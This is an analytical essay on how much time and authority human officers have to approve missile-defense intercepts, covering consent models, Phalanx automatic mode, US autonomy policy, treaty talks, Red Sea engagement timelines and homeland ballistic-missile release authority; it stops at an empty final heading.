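With **consent for each target**, the launcher does not fire until an officer has looked at the track's speed, height, heading and computer classification and approved the shot. This officer knows more than anyone who decides earlier, because the missile is already in flight and the sensors have measured it. If consent comes too late, the launch log shows intercepts close to the ship or shots the crew never took. If officers consent without thinking, the log looks normal. A navy can test for this by planting false tracks in exercises and counting how many the officers refuse. If they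 refuse none, the consent step is only adding delay.

Under group consent, the officer approves a whole raid at once, so four Mach 3 missiles need a single 10 s check instead of four checks of under 4 s each. The officer knows which tracks are on the screen at that moment, but the group can change afterwards. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes a case from land warfare in which a brigade sends drones against a tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier, and the formation scatters before the drones arrive. It is unclear whether the drones may then hunt for single tanks, or whether the commander has judged those targets.

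In missile defense, the equivalent error is firing on a friendly aircraft that flies into the approved sector behind the raid. A navy could approve numbered tracks instead of a sector, but any missile that appeared after the approval would then need a new one. Investigators can find the error by comparing the tracks on the officer's list with the tracks the ship fired at.

In **a veto during a countdown**, the system announces a target and fires unless someone stops it. The operator knows what the system proposes and how many seconds remain, but may not know why it chose that target. A distracted operator leaves the same record as one who agreed, so the best test is again to plant false tracks, this time to count how many launches the crew stops.

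A countdown also delays the shot. In Case B, a 10 s wait halves the intercept distance, to about 4 km. The system could instead launch at once and let the officer abort in flight, which gives the officer about 10 s in Case B and 22 s in Case A without delaying the intercept. Each false alarm would use up an interceptor, and the approach works only if the interceptor self-destructs on command.

**Advance permission.** A commander permits the system to fire at anything that meets set criteria. The commander knows the intelligence, the local air traffic and the rules of engagement, and may have had weeks to think about them. The particular missile is unknown. Four kinds of limit narrow what the permission covers, and each can fail differently:

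| Limit | Example | What can go wrong | How it shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area | Only tracks from a sector with no air routes | The ship moves and the sector swings across a route | The ship's log, laid over a map of air traffic |
| Time | Lapses after an hour | The watch renews it by habit | A string of renewals with no change in the threat |
| Target type | Only very fast, very low tracks | A false or misread track meets the criteria | A wrong shot that broke no rule |
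| Alert level | Only after a report of a launch | A false alarm, or nobody lowers the level | Long spells in automatic mode with no attack |

The budget can help set these limits. A sea-skimmer that appears at the horizon leaves at least 30 s if it flies slower than about Mach 1.9. The commander could let the system fire without consent only at tracks that fly below 50 m and faster than Mach 1.9, and require consent for all others. No airliner would meet both criteria, but a false track might. Radar interference can create false tracks, like the ballistic missile track that preceded the 2003 F-18 shootdown.

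The same rule would fail against a subsonic missile that appears from behind a headland 10 km away. Such a missile is slow but leaves about 17 s. A rule based on seconds left would cover it, but would also cover an airliner that the radar detects late.

A ship can also automate some of its responses and leave others to a person. In Chuter's article, Bradbeer wanted machines to reconfigure a ship's systems and start countermeasures. Jamming and decoys destroy nothing, and using them by mistake does little harm. If they start automatically, the officer can use all 15 s of Case B to decide whether to launch the interceptor.

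### Whether advance permission is human control

Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that navies have used since 1980 to defend ships at close range, most clearly illustrates the case for counting a decision made in advance as human control. A person normally controls the gun directly, but when more threats arrive than a person can follow, the operator can switch it to an automatic mode that picks and engages targets itself. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, identifies two human judgments in this process. A commander authorizes the ship to defend itself with the gun, and an operator decides when to switch to automatic fire.

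Horowitz, whose Pentagon office rewrote the US policy on autonomous weapons in 2023, argues that talk of a "loop" implies a continuous control that ordinary weapons never had. A pilot who fires a radar-guided missile also gives the missile control over the last part of the attack. In his view, the important things are that a person makes an informed decision before force is used and that a person answers for it.

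The time budget strengthens his argument. In Case B, a commander can give the decision 15 s of attention during the attack or days of thought beforehand, and it isn't obvious that the 15 s allow more judgment. A commander who sets the criteria in port can consult lawyers, study air routes and test the rule against recorded traffic. Even the US homeland defense, which has minutes to respond, works under engagement rules settled before any launch.

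Critics reply that approving a kind of attack in advance is not the same as judging a particular one. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that the person who activates an autonomous weapon may not know which target it will strike, or when and where. Yet the laws of war require the attacker to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions. Those duties depend on circumstances that someone writing a rule beforehand can't know. The British Tornado shot down in 2003 met the conditions for firing, so two people died without anyone having to break a rule.

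The evidence on crews' power to stop an engagement also favours the critics. The Patriot crews had that power, but both aircraft were still shot down. Horowitz writes that crews have used Phalanx safely for decades, including in the Red Sea, but he doesn't give the number of hours in automatic mode or of wrong engagements. A navy that wanted to support his claim could publish both figures, along with the share of planted false tracks for which its crews stopped the engagement in time.

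But the critics' legal argument is weaker in missile defense than elsewhere. When an object comes in at Mach 3, 5 m above open sea, there are no civilians near the target to weigh against the military gain, so the decision depends almost entirely on whether the object is a missile. Its speed and height nearly settle that, so a commander who has decided in advance how to treat such objects has in effect decided about this one. A commander can't do the same for an aircraft at 8,000 feet near an air route, because that decision depends on facts about that particular aircraft. Over a city, someone also has to weigh where the debris will fall.

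The time between the permission and the shot also matters. An operator who switches Phalanx to automatic with six missiles on the screen has come close to judging those six. If Phalanx is left in automatic overnight and fires at dawn, the person on watch may not have judged the target at all.

On these grounds, advance permission is a reasonable form of human control in Case B and against the late-detected glider, provided the criteria are narrow and the permission expires. Lack of time doesn't justify it for a single missile in the other cases, though a navy might still choose it there to fire earlier and save interceptors or to spare a tired crew. Lack of time does justify it in a large raid, since eight subsonic missiles arriving together leave about 10 s for each.

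### What the policies require

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive that Horowitz's office rewrote, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each shot. The systems must finish an engagement within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or ask the operator again. Operators must also have clear procedures for switching functions on and off. These requirements are similar to the limits on area and time described above.

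The directive treats missile defense as a special case. Senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. The Pentagon exempts systems that defend crewed ships or staffed bases against "time-critical or saturation attacks", as long as an operator supervises them and the targets are objects, not people. It also exempts non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, which would include some jamming. In 2012 the exemption for defensive systems covered only local defense, but the 2023 text adds networked defense, in which the weapon may be away from the place it protects. The person supervising the launcher may therefore not be the one under attack.

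An exemption for targets that are objects does not keep people out of danger, as the Patriot shootdowns showed.

"Appropriate" has no agreed definition. According to Just Security, American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level changes with circumstances, including the time available. The time budget therefore directly affects what the directive requires, and an officer with 78 s and an officer with 15 s could both meet it by doing different things. But a service can also cite a shortage of time without showing how it calculated the time available. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks.

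American officials often describe a stricter rule than the written one. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a defense official said that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities. Horowitz says the phrase is not in the directive and that his office left it out on purpose. The official's statement is also hard to reconcile with an exemption for systems that select and engage targets under supervision.

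Other documents from 2026 move towards human supervision. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, describes a revision of US targeting doctrine, approved in April, that anticipates "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". Ship defense in automatic mode has worked that way for decades, so the doctrine would extend the arrangement to attacks where there is much more time to decide. The Pentagon told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

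In June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and a review every year. The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and correct it when needed, which a veto or an off switch would satisfy. As of late November, the Pentagon does not appear to have published the update. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that the existing categories are defined mainly by the operator's role, so changing those definitions could move a ship's defenses from one category to another without a change to the equipment.

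The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the 2027 defense bill would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law and require that commanders can exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over force, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Responsibility alone doesn't ensure human judgment, because a commander can be held responsible for a shot that nobody judged.

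Allied policy wording is no more exact. The Cove, an Australian Army website, counts three policy formulas among Australia's coalition partners, all based on the same law. Britain, for example, calls for human involvement appropriate to the context. Two allied ships in one formation could therefore face the same missile under different formulas, neither of which specifies how long an officer must look at the track.

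### The treaty talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. In 2025 their experts were still debating definitions. Anews reports that before the treaty's review conference in Geneva in November 2026, the expert group agreed on elements of a possible instrument but not on whether it should be legally binding.

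The conference ended on 21 November with a mandate to develop an instrument within two years. According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), the experts may recommend that it become a binding protocol. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules, which 163 states had called for in a UN committee the month before.

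Most current proposals would probably leave missile defense legal. The Red Cross repeated its 2021 proposal to ban some autonomous weapons and restrict the rest. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, would ban those that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control. An interceptor aimed at a missile would normally be restricted rather than banned, and the restrictions would determine how broadly a person could authorize its use in advance. The phrase "meaningfully control" is the most likely to cause trouble, because a ship in automatic mode could fail that test as critics interpret it.

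Horowitz writes that the United States has consistently opposed that phrase because it implies more supervision than many existing guided weapons allow. The convention works by consensus, so any state can block a text. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) lists the United States, Russia and Israel among the opponents of binding commitments. All three rely on missile defenses, so a rule that required consent for every interceptor would have little chance of adoption.

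## What the Red Sea engagements show about real timelines

From October 2023 the Houthis, an Iran-backed movement that controls much of northern Yemen, attacked ships in the Red Sea and the Gulf of Aden with drones, cruise missiles and anti-ship ballistic missiles. Nobody had used anti-ship ballistic missiles in war before. American destroyers shot down many of the drones and missiles, and some of the captains have since described the fighting. Only one seems to have given a time in seconds, and it is far shorter than the two minutes the budget leaves an officer in Case C, the ballistic missile fired from 300 km away.

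### "Nine to 20 seconds"

Commander Jeremy Robertson, who captained USS *Carney*, spoke to reporters on 20 May 2024, the day after the ship came home to Florida. *USS Carney had ‘seconds’ to respond to anti-ship ballistic missiles* (Nieberg, 2024) quotes his account of how the crew responds. The crew asks, "Is it inbound? Is it in the envelope that we can engage?" and then makes sure that nobody is on the open deck, where a launch could injure them. Robertson said this takes "anywhere from nine to 20 seconds" from start to finish.

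In the published quotes, Robertson doesn't say which events mark the start and end of the time given. Nieberg writes that the crew had mere seconds to respond, and Stancy writes in *Inside the USS Carney's harrowing and unprecedented deployment* that the sailors had "just a handful of breaths" to decide. Both reporters treat the figure as the time available, but Robertson's words fit the time the crew took at least as well.

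The time budget does not include clearing the deck. In *USS Carney*, Rooney (2024) tells how Justin Parker, a radar technician, heard the order "clear the weatherdecks" on 19 October 2023, which he had never heard before, and then immediately heard missiles leaving the ship. Unless a captain keeps everyone inside while the ship is within range, clearing the deck takes seconds from the time left for a human decision.

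### What officers on other ships said

In early 2024 CBS News reported from USS *Mason* that crew members "often have only seconds to decide" whether to engage and with which weapon. The wording is the reporter's and covers drones as well as ballistic missiles. A drone flying at 200 km/h needs more than eight minutes to reach the reference ship from the ship's radar horizon, so "seconds" can be right for drones only if the crew detects or identifies them late.

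Epstein's *A US Navy captain was in disbelief* includes an account by Commander Justin Smith, captain of the *Mason*, of the first ballistic missiles his ship encountered, in November 2023. Smith praised his team's work from detection to getting the system ready to engage, but gave no times. The missiles came within 10 nautical miles of the ship, according to Scripps News, and fell into the sea. US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the region, described the *Mason* as the target. Epstein thought it unclear whether the Houthis were aiming at the warships, at the tanker the warships had just rescued from pirates, or at neither.

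USS *Laboon* was the first US Navy ship to engage a ballistic missile in combat, according to Fabey's *In Red Sea, US Navy battles missiles, unmanned threats, and misinformation campaign*. The public accounts of that engagement and USS *Stockdale*'s give the number of weapons but no times in seconds. Official releases are even less precise. CENTCOM (2024) announced that USS *Gravely* and other forces had destroyed a ballistic missile and two drones launched towards the ship on 3 April 2024 "between approximately 3:49 to 10:00 a.m.", a period of more than six hours.

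### What the figure could measure

Twenty seconds can't be the missile's flight time. On the kind of arc assumed in Case C, a missile that flies for 20 s travels only about 2 km. Even one fired at a ship 100 km away would fly for about 140 s.

The 9 to 20 s could have been the whole engagement window if the *Carney*'s radar found the missiles late, but a destroyer watching for this threat would have had to miss most of the flight. In Case C, with an intercept at 30 km, the window is that short if first detection comes 62 to 73 s before impact, when the missile has been flying for about three minutes and is already descending. Robertson also told reporters that on some days there was a launch but nothing reached the Red Sea, so his crew heard of at least some launches that never endangered anyone.

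The crew may instead have learned late that the missile was coming its way. On Case C's path, an error of 10 m/s in the measured speed moves the predicted impact point by about 3.5 km, and the missile can steer as it falls. Working out which ship is the target can be hard even afterwards. CENTCOM's *April 9 Red Sea Update* (2024) says only that a missile the *Mason* had helped destroy was "likely targeting" the merchant ship *Yorktown*. But Robertson puts "Is it inbound?" among the questions his crew answers within the 9 to 20 s, so that interval already includes the time spent finding out. A destroyer that protects a group of ships can also fire before it knows which of them the missile is aimed at.

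The time to the last useful launch is a closer match. In Case C, an SM-2 launch is useful only between about 90 s and 53 s before impact, a window of 37 s. That is the right order of magnitude, though the window would be longer if the interceptor could reach higher or the captain accepted a closer intercept.

Robertson seems to have been giving his crew's response time, from when the combat system showed a worrying track to the launch. His questions sound like a checklist, and the last one before he mentions the deck is whether the missile is within reach. This is an inference, since the published quotes don't settle it. If it is right, people and machines together used 9 to 20 s, which may be much less than they had. The people took 1 to 12 s if the interval includes all 8 s of the reference machine time, and longer if the track was already firm when the clock started.

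Either way, the crews were confirming rather than making a fresh judgment, and confirming takes 4 to 10 s in laboratory tasks. They also had a reason to be quick, because an early first shot leaves time for another. The 9 to 20 s therefore does not prove that ballistic missiles leave a person no more time than that. The Navy could settle the question by publishing the times of first detection, firm track, order to fire and launch for a single engagement.

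### The missile that reached USS *Gravely*

At about 11:30 p.m. on 30 January 2024, Houthi forces fired one anti-ship cruise missile towards the Red Sea, and the *Gravely* shot it down without damage or injuries, according to CENTCOM (2024). The release did not include how close the missile came. In CNN's *US warship had close call with Houthi missile in Red Sea*, four US officials said that the missile got within a mile of the ship before its Phalanx gun shot it down, and that destroyers had until then intercepted such missiles at eight miles or more.

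Nobody has published the missile's speed. If it was a subsonic sea-skimmer like the one in Case A, the distances convert to these times:

| Distance from the ship | Time to impact | Significance for the reference ship |
|---|---|---|
| 27.6 km | 96 s | Missile rises over the radar horizon |
| 17.3 km | 60 s | Last launch for an intercept at eight miles |
| 12.9 km (8 miles) | 45 s | Nearest usual intercept, according to CNN |
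| 5 km | 17 s | First detection any closer leaves no useful interceptor shot |
| 1.6 to 1.9 km (1 mile) | 6 s | Phalanx engagement |

The distance in the last row varies because CNN reports a mile and Navy Times' *A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely* reports a nautical mile. This changes the time by less than a second. The table also shows that the usual intercepts were not hurried. An officer on the reference ship can take about 28 s to decide, in addition to the 8 s of machine time, and still hit a missile at eight miles.

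The official who confirmed the engagement to Navy Times declined to explain why the ship had to use its Phalanx gun, but denied that the Houthis' attacks had become more sophisticated. Jan van Tol, a retired Navy captain, suggested that the missile may have flown so low that the radar detected it late, or that the ship may have fired its five-inch gun and missed. It was also unclear whether the *Gravely* carried Evolved SeaSparrow interceptors, which have a far longer range than Phalanx, or had fired any. Commander Brian Sánchez, who commanded the *Gravely*, later discussed the engagement on the Sea Control podcast episode *Red Sea Combat with CDR Brian C. Sánchez*.

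The simplest of these explanations, a single missed interceptor, isn't enough unless something else prevented the crew from firing again. Under the budget, if one interceptor had missed at eight miles and the crew had taken 5 s to see the miss, the reference ship would still have had time for three more shots, the last of them meeting the missile just under 3 km away.

Late detection explains more. If the radar first detected the missile at 10 km, the ship would have time for two shots if the officer approved the first at once, but only one if the officer took an ordinary 10 s to decide. If that shot missed, only the gun would be left. This sequence is plausible and needs no advanced missile, but no public evidence confirms it.

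Six seconds is too short for a person to make a new decision, so their part must largely come earlier, in choosing the mode of the Phalanx gun, which fires up to 75 rounds a second. The press accounts don't report which mode the *Gravely*'s gun was in. The engagement also suggests that the reference keep-out range of 2 km is a little cautious against a subsonic missile, since an intercept inside that range did no harm. Moving the limit in to one mile would give the officer in Case A only about 2 s more.

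### What crews and shore staff did beforehand

Robertson told reporters that his sailors' reactions became "very instinctual" and that they were doing "all of our pre-planned responses". He said he needed complete confidence in his tactical action officers. Lieutenant (junior grade) Haven Vickers of the *Carney* told Rooney that the whole crew fell back on its training, "starting from the very beginning". Robertson said most of the crew's anxiety came after the first engagement, before the attacks had settled into a pattern.

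Some of that training came out of a 2016 missile attack on the *Mason* in the same waters. Rear Admiral Fred Pyle told CSIS that the Navy found problems in how those engagements went. The Navy then paid for simulators and for exercises off the American coast that put watch teams under stress like that of a real attack. Pyle said the Navy was also testing rings that measure sailors' sleep and stress, to give commanders an objective sign of who is fit to take a watch. That bears on Hawley's point that people find it hard to stay alert while nothing happens.

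The Navy also sent corrections from shore. According to The War Zone, Vice Admiral Brendan McLane said in January 2025 that analysts had taken about 40 days to process the data from the first Red Sea engagement, but had since cut this to about 48 hours. Their findings included a software problem, which specialists flew out to fix, and which buttons an operator should press in a given situation. Ships heading for the area trained with a regularly updated "Red Sea Syllabus".

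Support could come faster than that. According to Defense One (2025), Vice Admiral Brad Cooper, then CENTCOM's deputy commander, told a conference that at least three times, staff ashore had used a ship's data to adjust its radar and tactics in the six to nine hours before it "went in harm's way."

Radar settings matter because late detection loses more time than anything else in the time budget. In *US destroyer commanding officer touts reach-back support for Aegis operations*, Fabey quotes Robertson as saying that the difference between morning and evening can affect the Aegis combat system's performance. Experts on shore helped the sailors match the system to the conditions. If a wrong setting means that the radar first detects a subsonic missile 5 km closer to the ship, the officer loses about 17 s. A shore analyst who gets the setting right the day before can therefore give the officer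 more time than any display on the ship could during the attack.

### Slow targets were harder than fast ones

Officers interviewed for *Red Sea Attacks Are Testing Combat Information Centers Aboard U.S. Navy Warships* (Ziezulewicz, 2025) worried less about ballistic missiles than about drones. "When a missile gets fired, I know what that is," one serving officer said. He added that drones behave like airplanes, which can be friendly or hostile.

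A former destroyer captain described how a ship can confuse a friendly aircraft with an enemy drone. An unknown track at 10,000 feet, flying at 340 knots towards the carrier, is probably an American F/A-18, and other systems on the ship soon confirm it. But if an enemy drone appears at the same bearing and range, a little lower, the radar or the sailors can swap the two tracks. Crews learn to select a doubtful track, check it and interrogate it again, which he called hard with a couple of aircraft and "very, very hard" with 15 aircraft plus missiles and drones. The ships also share identifications over Link 16, and a coordinator can impose an identification on the whole network even if another ship disagrees.

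On 22 December 2024, during a long Houthi attack with drones and missiles, the cruiser *Gettysburg* shot down an F/A-18 from the carrier it was escorting. In January 2025 the Navy had three investigations under way. An aircraft at 340 knots takes almost five minutes to fly 50 km, but a crew can spend all of that time trying to identify an ambiguous track, so this type of error can happen even when there are minutes to decide. The *Vincennes* and Patriot shootdowns fit the same pattern.

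Clutter caused a related problem. The former captain said that radars in the area often show what looks like an object approaching the ship at 780 knots, which then vanishes. Crews delete these false tracks so routinely, he said, that "you could end up dropping a missile". He blamed sand in the air, among other things, and said that the ship's settings have to match its exact location. At 780 knots, just above the speed of sound, a real missile would take about 69 s to arrive from the reference ship's horizon, and waiting to see whether the track vanishes would use up part of that time.

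### How many missiles came at once

By mid-January 2025 Navy ships, aircraft and submarines had engaged more than 400 drones and missiles, according to The War Zone. About two weeks later Cooper said that US forces had shot down 480 drones alone, which probably reflects a wider count that includes the other services. He also counted 170 Houthi attacks on US Navy warships in 15 months, or one every two to three days across the whole force. The table shows four of the raids for which the Navy or the Pentagon has published figures:

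| Date | Ships | Weapons stopped | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 October 2023 | *Carney* | 15 drones, 4 cruise missiles | 10 hours |
| 26 December 2023 | *Laboon*, with carrier aircraft | 12 drones, 3 ballistic missiles, 2 cruise missiles | 10 hours |
| 11 November 2024 | *Stockdale* and *Spruance* | 8 drones, 5 ballistic missiles, 3 cruise missiles | Not published |
| 30 November to 1 December 2024 | *Stockdale* and *O'Kane* | 3 ballistic missiles and several drones | Up to two days |

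Rooney gives the figures for the *Carney*, and Nieberg gives those for the *Laboon*. SOFX's *US Navy Destroyers Intercept Houthi Missile and Drone Attack* (2024) reports the first *Stockdale* raid. CENTCOM (2024) reports the second, in which the two destroyers were escorting merchant ships.

The *Carney*'s 19 targets came at an average of about one every half hour. Some surely came close together, but Navy Times reported early in 2024, based on CENTCOM's statements, that crews had mostly dealt with one or two targets at a time. Van Tol said it remained to be seen how they would handle a coordinated salvo. The November 2024 raid was the most demanding of the four. If all eight missiles had arrived together and the two ships had shared them equally, an officer handling four would have had about 19 s for each if all were subsonic sea-skimmers, or about 31 s if all were like the one in Case C.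 Either is enough time to confirm each shot. None of the four raids was nearly as demanding as the case of eight simultaneous Mach 3 missiles, which leaves 2 s for each.

Interceptor use slowed after the first months. CBS News reported in early 2024 that the Navy had fired about 100 Standard missiles, the family that includes the SM-2 and SM-6, and McLane's January 2025 count was at least 200. The Navy fired about as many in the following 11 months as in the first four. Robertson said crews had begun to use their five-inch guns because "the targets were predictable enough", and carrier aircraft and jamming handled some of the drones instead. There may also have been fewer targets.

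### What the record leaves out

Most of these accounts come from people who took part and did well, speaking to reporters with their service's approval. Robertson gave his figure from memory, and McLane said the Navy prefers recorded data because "human memory is fallible." The recordings run to terabytes for a single engagement and would answer most of the questions raised here, but the Navy has not released them. *Danger for Sailors Grows as Houthi Missile Gets Within 1 Mile* (2024) reported that officials refused to discuss almost every engagement beyond its outcome. There had been more than 40 engagements by then.

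The warships defended themselves successfully but did not protect every merchant ship. Epstein writes that some ballistic missiles got past the defenses and struck merchant ships, and that one attack in March 2024 killed several civilians. Another hit an oil tanker on 18 May, the day before the *Carney* got home. Nobody has published how much warning the nearest destroyer had in those cases, or whether it fired. Those details would show more about the limits of decision time than the interceptions do.

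The anonymous former captain thought luck played a large part. He said a ship's radar or other systems could crash easily, and that one such failure, a misaligned Phalanx or a piece of clutter at the wrong moment could be enough for the ship to be hit. Van Tol observed that the Houthis' weapons didn't appear to be "very high-performance". The Red Sea therefore offers evidence about Case A and something like Case C, from crews who knew an attack was likely. It offers almost none about Case B, the Mach 3 sea-skimmer, which is the case where it is unclear whether a person has time to decide.

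### Accounts from 2025 and 2026

In June 2025 Cooper told US senators that ships could move freely in the Red Sea again. Fabey reports in *CENTCOM official notes US naval freedom of navigation in Red Sea* that an American bombing campaign had ended and both sides were honouring a ceasefire. There were more engagements that year, but no captain appears to have published another figure in seconds.

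Accounts of ships' engagements with Iranian missiles in the 2026 fighting also seem to omit the time from detection to launch. In a press call on 4 May 2026 about an operation named Project Freedom, Cooper, by then CENTCOM's commander, described American action in two bodies of water (transcript in CENTCOM 2026).

In principle, the Iranian missiles could have tested both the longest and shortest times a crew has to respond. A destroyer helping to defend Israel faces missiles from more than 1,000 km away, which fly for eight minutes or longer. The *Carney* shot down one such medium-range missile in April 2024. A destroyer 100 km off the Iranian coast would have a little over two minutes against a ballistic missile, and about 27 s against a Mach 3 sea-skimmer that appeared at its horizon. No navy has published timings for such engagements. Robertson's 9 to 20 s is the only public figure from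 combat at sea, and it probably measures how fast a prepared crew acts.

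## Who may order an intercept in homeland ballistic missile defense

A destroyer captain in the Red Sea could order a shot from the ship's own control room, but firing an interceptor to protect an American city requires permission from a headquarters thousands of kilometres from the silo. There is more time to get that permission because the attacking missile takes about half an hour to arrive.

The Ground-based Midcourse Defense system, the only American system designed to stop intercontinental missiles, aims at warheads while they coast through space. In April 2018 officials told Congress that it had 44 interceptors in Alaska and California and would have 64 by 2023 (House Armed Services Committee, *Fiscal Year 2019 Budget Request for Missile Defense and Missile Defeat Programs*, 2019). The Pentagon later cancelled the redesigned kill vehicle, the part that hits the warhead, and the total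 stayed at 44, so whoever approves a launch has few interceptors to use.

### The published sequence

The U.S. Army's *Ground-based Midcourse Defense Operations* (2019), the manual for the soldiers who run the system, lists the 14 steps of an engagement but gives no times for them. The table combines some of the steps and shows who or what carries out each one.

| Step | What happens | Automatic or human |
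|---|---|---|
| 1 | Infrared satellites detect the launch, and a ground station alerts the crews | Automatic |
| 2 | Radars near the launch site and Navy ships start to track the missile | Mostly automatic |
| 3 | The fire control computer predicts the impact point and goes on alert if it lies in a defended area | Automatic, though the crew can also do it by hand |
| 4 | The crew checks the track against the engagement criteria and asks for weapons free | Human |
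| 5 | The release authority permits an engagement of that threat | Human |
| 6 | Two crew members change the status from hold to free | Human |
| 7 | The computer assigns interceptors, and the crew changes the number if it disagrees | Automatic, with a human check |
| 8 | The computer picks the moment, sends the interceptor its instructions and launches it | Automatic |
| 9 | The kill vehicle checks its position by the stars, receives updates, picks out the warhead and steers into it | Automatic |
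| 10 | A radar at sea may assess the hit, and the crew turns to the next threat | Mixed |

A "weapons free" order is narrower in homeland ballistic missile defense than for most air defense crews. It covers one designated target, and the release authority must repeat it for each additional target.

Once the status is free, the computer sets the launch time, and nobody presses a button at the moment of firing. The computer may delay the launch until the radar can better distinguish the warhead from the debris around it, so human approval can come minutes before the interceptor leaves.

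In the meantime the crew can still stop the launch. Operators can hold interceptors in reserve or use a panel of switches to block the launch signal between the computer and the silos. Of the two spoken orders, "cease fire" stops further launches but lets interceptors in flight continue, while "hold fire" is an emergency order to stop those too, if that is technically possible. The arrangement combines consent for each target with a veto until launch and sometimes after it.

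### What the second person checks

Two crews of five run the system, one in Colorado and one beside the silos at Fort Greely, Alaska, and either can take over from the other. The officer who relays the release authority's decision from US Northern Command, the headquarters for homeland defense, cannot change the weapons status. Changing it from hold to free takes two crew members at the same site, one to start the change and one to confirm it. Changing it back also takes two people.

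The rule protects well against a single person who misunderstands an order or acts without one, but less well against a false track. The system deliberately feeds the same track data to every linked terminal, so the second person sees the same evidence as the first. That person can confirm that somebody gave the order, but has little independent way to confirm that the missile is real. A second person watching the same display could easily miss an error like the one described earlier, in which a Patriot battery fired at a false ballistic missile track.

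The crew can check a warning independently because satellites detect heat and radars in several places detect the object itself. A false alarm in one sensor should not appear in the others, so the crew should be able to catch it if there is time to compare them.

### What is settled before the launch

By the time a missile is in the air, people have already made most of the decisions about it. The U.S. Army manual describes a battle plan that the operators load into the computer, with four parts:

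- the geographical area to defend
- the strategy, which contains the list of defended places and the thresholds for assigning interceptors
- further limits on how the computer may engage a threat
- the number of interceptors to hold in reserve

Northern Command defines the engagement criteria. Firing guidance can come from the President or be approved in advance at the level of the Secretary of Defense. Legal advisers do their work during planning, and every crew member must know the commander's intent before starting a shift. Because time is short and the silos can't move, the plan fixes a minimum number of interceptors for each engagement.

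According to the manual, the fire control system "was designed to operate autonomously", and the Army then developed a method called management by exception to keep people in charge of it. The computer proposes and carries out the engagement according to the plan, and the crew steps in when the plan no longer fits.

One reason for an operator to step in is the possibility of a second wave of missiles. The computer can respond only to threats it has detected, and at four or more interceptors for each object, a first wave could empty the silos. An operator who has read intelligence that more launches are coming can hold some interceptors back, but the computer won't do this unless a person tells it to. This choice could decide which city goes undefended, so the crew needs guidance from higher headquarters.

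While a missile is in flight, people mostly confirm that it fits criteria set in peacetime and decide how many interceptors to fire at it. They can make a fuller judgment if something looks wrong.

### Who holds the authority

The President has delegated weapons release authority to Northern Command, according to *Understanding the Indications and Warning Efforts of U.S. Ballistic Missile Defense* (Hensley, Caviness and colleagues, 2015), which cites joint military doctrine for the claim. The lead author was then deputy director of intelligence for Northern Command and its sister organisation, the North American Aerospace Defense Command. Strategic Command, which controls the nuclear forces and at that time coordinated missile defense planning worldwide, could not order an intercept.

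The delegation makes sense for this weapon. If a warhead is heading for Los Angeles, the President has hardly any political question left to decide, and an interceptor launched in error would usually just waste money and deplete the stock of interceptors. There is also some risk of alarming Russia, which has its own warning radars, because interceptors launched from Alaska at a North Korean missile fly out over the North Pacific towards the Russian Far East. But most governments would accept that risk to save a city.

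How far down the delegation goes is less clear. The 2019 manual describes weapons control direction as coming from the commander of Northern Command. Elsewhere it includes an instruction for crews to keep "commander, USNORTHCOM and the weapons release authority" informed about the remaining interceptors, which could mean they are two people. The wording could be loose, or it could allow for a deputy or duty officer to hold the authority when the commander can't be reached, which would be sensible for a system that has to work at any hour. The public text doesn't name such a person.

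Public testimony adds little. In June 2021 General Glen VanHerck, then the commander, spoke of giving the President and the Secretary of Defense "decision space" when describing efforts to act before a launch, according to the House Armed Services Committee's *Fiscal Year 2022 Budget Request for Missile Defense and Missile Defeat Programs* (2022). This fits a division of labour in which national leaders make their decisions before a launch and the commander decides afterwards.

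### The North Korean launches of July 2009

Over the weekend of 4 July 2009, North Korea launched seven ballistic missiles. *Improving Aegis Ballistic Missile Defense Command and Control* (Williams, 2011) describes the discussions that followed between the Secretary of Defense and his senior commanders. There was a clear policy on who could release interceptors against a missile headed for the United States, but none for shorter-range missiles aimed at other countries.

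A U.S. ship in the Sea of Japan might detect a missile headed for Tokyo. Intercepting it would be regional defense for the United States but homeland defense for Japan, and the two governments may want different people to decide. The officer who fires may also be bringing the United States into a war, which is not a concern when the target is an American city.

In a February 2010 briefing to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the Navy proposed planning centrally and letting lower commanders act. It promoted "command by negation", under which a subordinate goes ahead unless a superior intervenes. Williams, a retired vice admiral, thought the time available might require the ship's captain to have the authority to order an intercept, though strategic considerations could instead place that authority at the highest level.

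Williams supported this by pointing out that a ship might have only seconds to engage. That can be true even if the missile flies for ten minutes, because a badly placed ship may be able to reach it only briefly. Windows aren't always that short, though. The reference ship has about two minutes in Case C, the ballistic missile from 300 km away. Williams also wanted the Navy to take responsibility for upgrading its own command system, and short windows support the argument for local control.

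Under command by negation, a captain fires unless a superior vetoes it, so the captain still fires if the superior's radio fails. In the homeland system, by contrast, the interceptors stay on hold if the link to the release authority breaks.

### Whether doctrine has changed since 2019

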